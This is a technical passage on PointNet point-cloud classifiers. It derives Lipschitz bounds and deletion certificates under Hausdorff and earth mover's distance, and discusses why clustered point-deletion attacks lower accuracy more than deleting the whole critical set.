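Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one cloud into another, treating each as a pile of material with total weight 1 spread equally over its points. Deleting one of 1,024 points inside the unit sphere moves the cloud by at most about 0.002 in this distance, even if the point was an isolated tip. Average pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to this distance, which agrees with the tiny shifts calculated earlier.

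Max pooling can lose the tip's whole contribution. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that when every cloud has exactly M points, max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of M with respect to earth mover's distance. This constant grows with the number of points, so no single value works for clouds of every size.

They also give examples of attention pooling that have no finite constant in either distance. These examples are consistent with the earlier bound for attention because that bound depends on the spread of the features, which is unlimited here since a point can lie arbitrarily far away.

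### What PointNet can and cannot approximate

Hausdorff distance also determines what a PointNet can learn. For clouds of a fixed size, Qi and colleagues' first theorem covers functions that are continuous in this distance. Bueno and Hylton extended the analysis to clouds of any size in *On the Representation Power of Set Pooling Networks* and proved that PointNet generally cannot approximate averages, such as the centre of mass. According to *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024), this limit applies to sets of three or more points.

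A PointNet can fail to approximate the average of even three points on a line. Suppose one set has two points almost exactly at 0 and one at 1, and another has one point at 0 and two almost exactly at 1. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is nearly zero, so a PointNet gives them nearly the same output. Their averages are about 1/3 and 2/3, so any common output is wrong by at least about 1/6 for one of them.

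Bueno and Hylton also prove that, when there is no limit on the size of the point sets, constant functions are the only ones that both PointNet and the same design with average pooling can approximate. Both designs can still classify ModelNet40, because the theorem applies only to approximations that are good on every possible set, including very unevenly sampled ones.

*On Transferring Transferability* tested this difference by training networks on small sets and testing them on larger ones. PointNet suited the task of finding the largest distance from the origin to any point, which depends only on where the points are. Average pooling did best at estimating a statistic of the distribution the points were drawn from.

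This limitation is an advantage when points are deleted, because an object's class should depend on its shape and not on how densely a scanner sampled each part. If a network is continuous in Hausdorff distance, its output changes little when a dense patch becomes sparser, as long as no hole opens up.

### Stability experiments

Nikolentzos and Skianis tested their bounds on small networks trained on ModelNet40, with 100 points per cloud and 64 features. The bounds held for all 4,950 pairs of 100 test clouds, but those for max pooling were "relatively loose" for the pooling step alone and "very loose" for the whole network. These networks had a single layer before pooling, and its constant can be calculated exactly. A full-sized PointNet has five layers before pooling, and multiplying the constants of more layers usually makes a bound looser.

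They then added one point to each test cloud, choosing the point farthest from the origin in the whole dataset. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and by 2.0 with average pooling. On average, the extra point moved a cloud farther than the typical distance to another object of the same class when measured by Hausdorff distance, but less than the typical distance when measured by earth mover's distance.

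Hausdorff distance is symmetric, so deleting an outlying point is as large a change as adding it. But an ordinary surface sample has no such point, so deleting one point leaves only a small gap.

In another test, adding small random noise to every word vector in a set of film reviews lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with max pooling and 13.6 with average pooling. Max pooling's advantage may not hold for point clouds, where *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* found it fragile under Gaussian noise. The experiments support the theory, but neither test deleted anything, so they don't measure robustness to deletion.

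### From the bound to a certificate

Turning the bound into a deletion certificate takes one more step. Write L for √K · L_head · L_h. If every deleted point has a survivor within ε, the score vector moves by at most L · ε. The worst case for the margin is that the predicted class's score falls while a rival's rises by the same amount, which changes their difference by √2 · L · ε. So the class cannot change if

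m(S) > √2 · L · ε.

The number of deleted points does not appear in this condition.

For example, a plain PointNet with K = 1,024 has √K = 32. If the product of L_h and L_head is 10 and the margin is 5, then L is 320, and the certificate applies only when ε is below 5 / (√2 · 320), or about 0.011.

If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a unit sphere, the area per point is about 0.0123 and neighbours are about 0.11 apart. Deleting even one point leaves a gap ten times the certificate's limit of 0.011, so the certificate doesn't cover any deletions. In a randomly sampled cloud, only about 3% of the points have a neighbour within 0.011.

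The assumed constants are probably too low. Plain PointNet has eight layers, five in h and three in the head. If each had a constant of 2, the product would be 256 instead of 10, and ε would have to be below 0.0005. A larger margin helps only if the constant doesn't grow in proportion. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles both the margin and the constant, so the limit on ε stays the same.

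The certificate becomes useful for very dense scans. With the original numbers, about 40,000 well-placed points are enough to put every position on the sphere within 0.011 of a point. In a scan of a million points, one could keep those and delete the other 960,000 with a guarantee that the class stays the same. As with Theorem 2, this is more useful for thinning a cloud than for defending against an adversary, who would delete neighbouring points to open a hole.

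### Tightening the certificate

The factor √K is the easiest part to improve. It comes from assuming that every feature falls by the full gap, which is impossible when only a few points are missing. A feature falls only if the deletion removes the point that supplied its maximum. All the features supplied by one deleted point together change by at most the distance between its feature vector and that of its nearest remaining point. If k critical points are deleted, the squared change in u(S) is therefore at most k · (L_h · ε)², and √k replaces √K whenever k is smaller than K. An average cloud has 429 critical points, so its factor is at most 21.

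Nikolentzos and Skianis prove a related result for clouds of equal size. They pair the points of the two clouds one to one, add up the distances within the pairs, and show that max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the smallest total over all such pairings. Their result also covers deletion, because padding a reduced cloud to its original size with copies of its remaining points doesn't change the maxima.

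In the illustration, this raises the permitted gap for a single deletion from 0.011 to 0.35, well above the spacing of 0.11. For five deletions the permitted gap is 0.16. Each point in an evenly spaced cloud has five or six neighbours at a distance of roughly 0.11, so after any five deletions, every deleted point still has at least one remaining neighbour. The same assumed network is therefore certified against every set of five deletions, and there are far too many such sets to check one by one. With seven deletions, an adversary can remove a point and all its neighbours, and the certificate fails. Randomly sampled clouds have sparser patches, so they would get a weaker guarantee.

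The bound can also be tightened because deletion only lowers features, so the margin can fall only through features that support the predicted class. In the five-point example, the general formula multiplies the gap between feature vectors by √3 for pooling and by another √3 for the head. With a gap of 1.7, this gives a maximum fall of 5.2, which is more than the original margin of 4.5. But only the first two features support the class, so the margin can fall by at most twice the gap, or about 3.5. This tighter bound certifies every deletion that leaves c, at least one of a and b, and at least one of d and e.

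The constant L_h is also pessimistic, because it must hold everywhere in space. A single pass through the network gives the exact feature vectors of the cloud's own points, so one can measure the gap between those vectors directly instead of bounding it with L_h. Measuring the gap separately for each feature and allowing any k deletions gives the order-statistic bound again.

The guarantee still requires a Lipschitz constant for the head. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so in practice one has to use an upper bound. Constraints during training can keep the constants small, but Nikolentzos and Skianis cite earlier work showing that such constraints can limit what a network can learn.

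### Why clusters may do more harm than the whole critical set

The same idea may explain why two experiments gave such different results. Deleting the whole critical set at once lowered PointNet's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points in Dovrat and colleagues' test, while deleting 200 points by repeatedly counting maxima lowered it by about 30 points in Zheng and colleagues' test.

Recounting also removes the substitutes that remain after deleting the critical set once. A substitute is often close to the point it replaces, so the two procedures probably leave very different gaps.

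If 1,024 points are placed at random on the unit sphere, deleting 429 of them at random typically leaves a largest gap of about 0.2. Deleting 200 points in one round cluster leaves a larger gap, with the cluster's centre about 0.9 from the nearest remaining point. Even deleting four separate clusters of 50 leaves gaps of more than 0.4. Real critical points tend to lie at corners and tips, so deleting all of them probably leaves larger gaps than random deletion does, but these should still be smaller than the gap left by a solid cluster.

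This explanation fits three findings. Zheng and colleagues' saliency attack deletes points in clusters, PointNet is weak when it loses points from one region, and Zhang and colleagues' attack, which tends not to delete points with close substitutes, does less damage.

Another possible cause is that an attack targets evidence for the predicted class, while deleting the whole critical set also removes evidence against it. This is a poor explanation for the loss of 30 points, because the counting rule doesn't use the head and so doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

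Clustering fits the evidence but has not been established as the cause. Neither group reported the gaps, and the observation about clusters concerns the saliency attack, not the counting rule. The two groups also trained their own networks, and Zheng and colleagues' PointNet apparently had alignment networks, which a missing cluster could also disturb.

A direct test would run the counting attack twice on one trained plain PointNet, deleting 200 points each time. The first run would be unrestricted. The second would skip any deletion that left a deleted point with no surviving point within, say, 0.15. A control would delete clusters of the same sizes as in the first run, but at random places on the object. If clustering is the main cause, the restricted attack should lose most of its effect and the random clusters should do substantial damage. If the restricted attack still lowers accuracy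 by about 30 percentage points, clustering is not the main cause.
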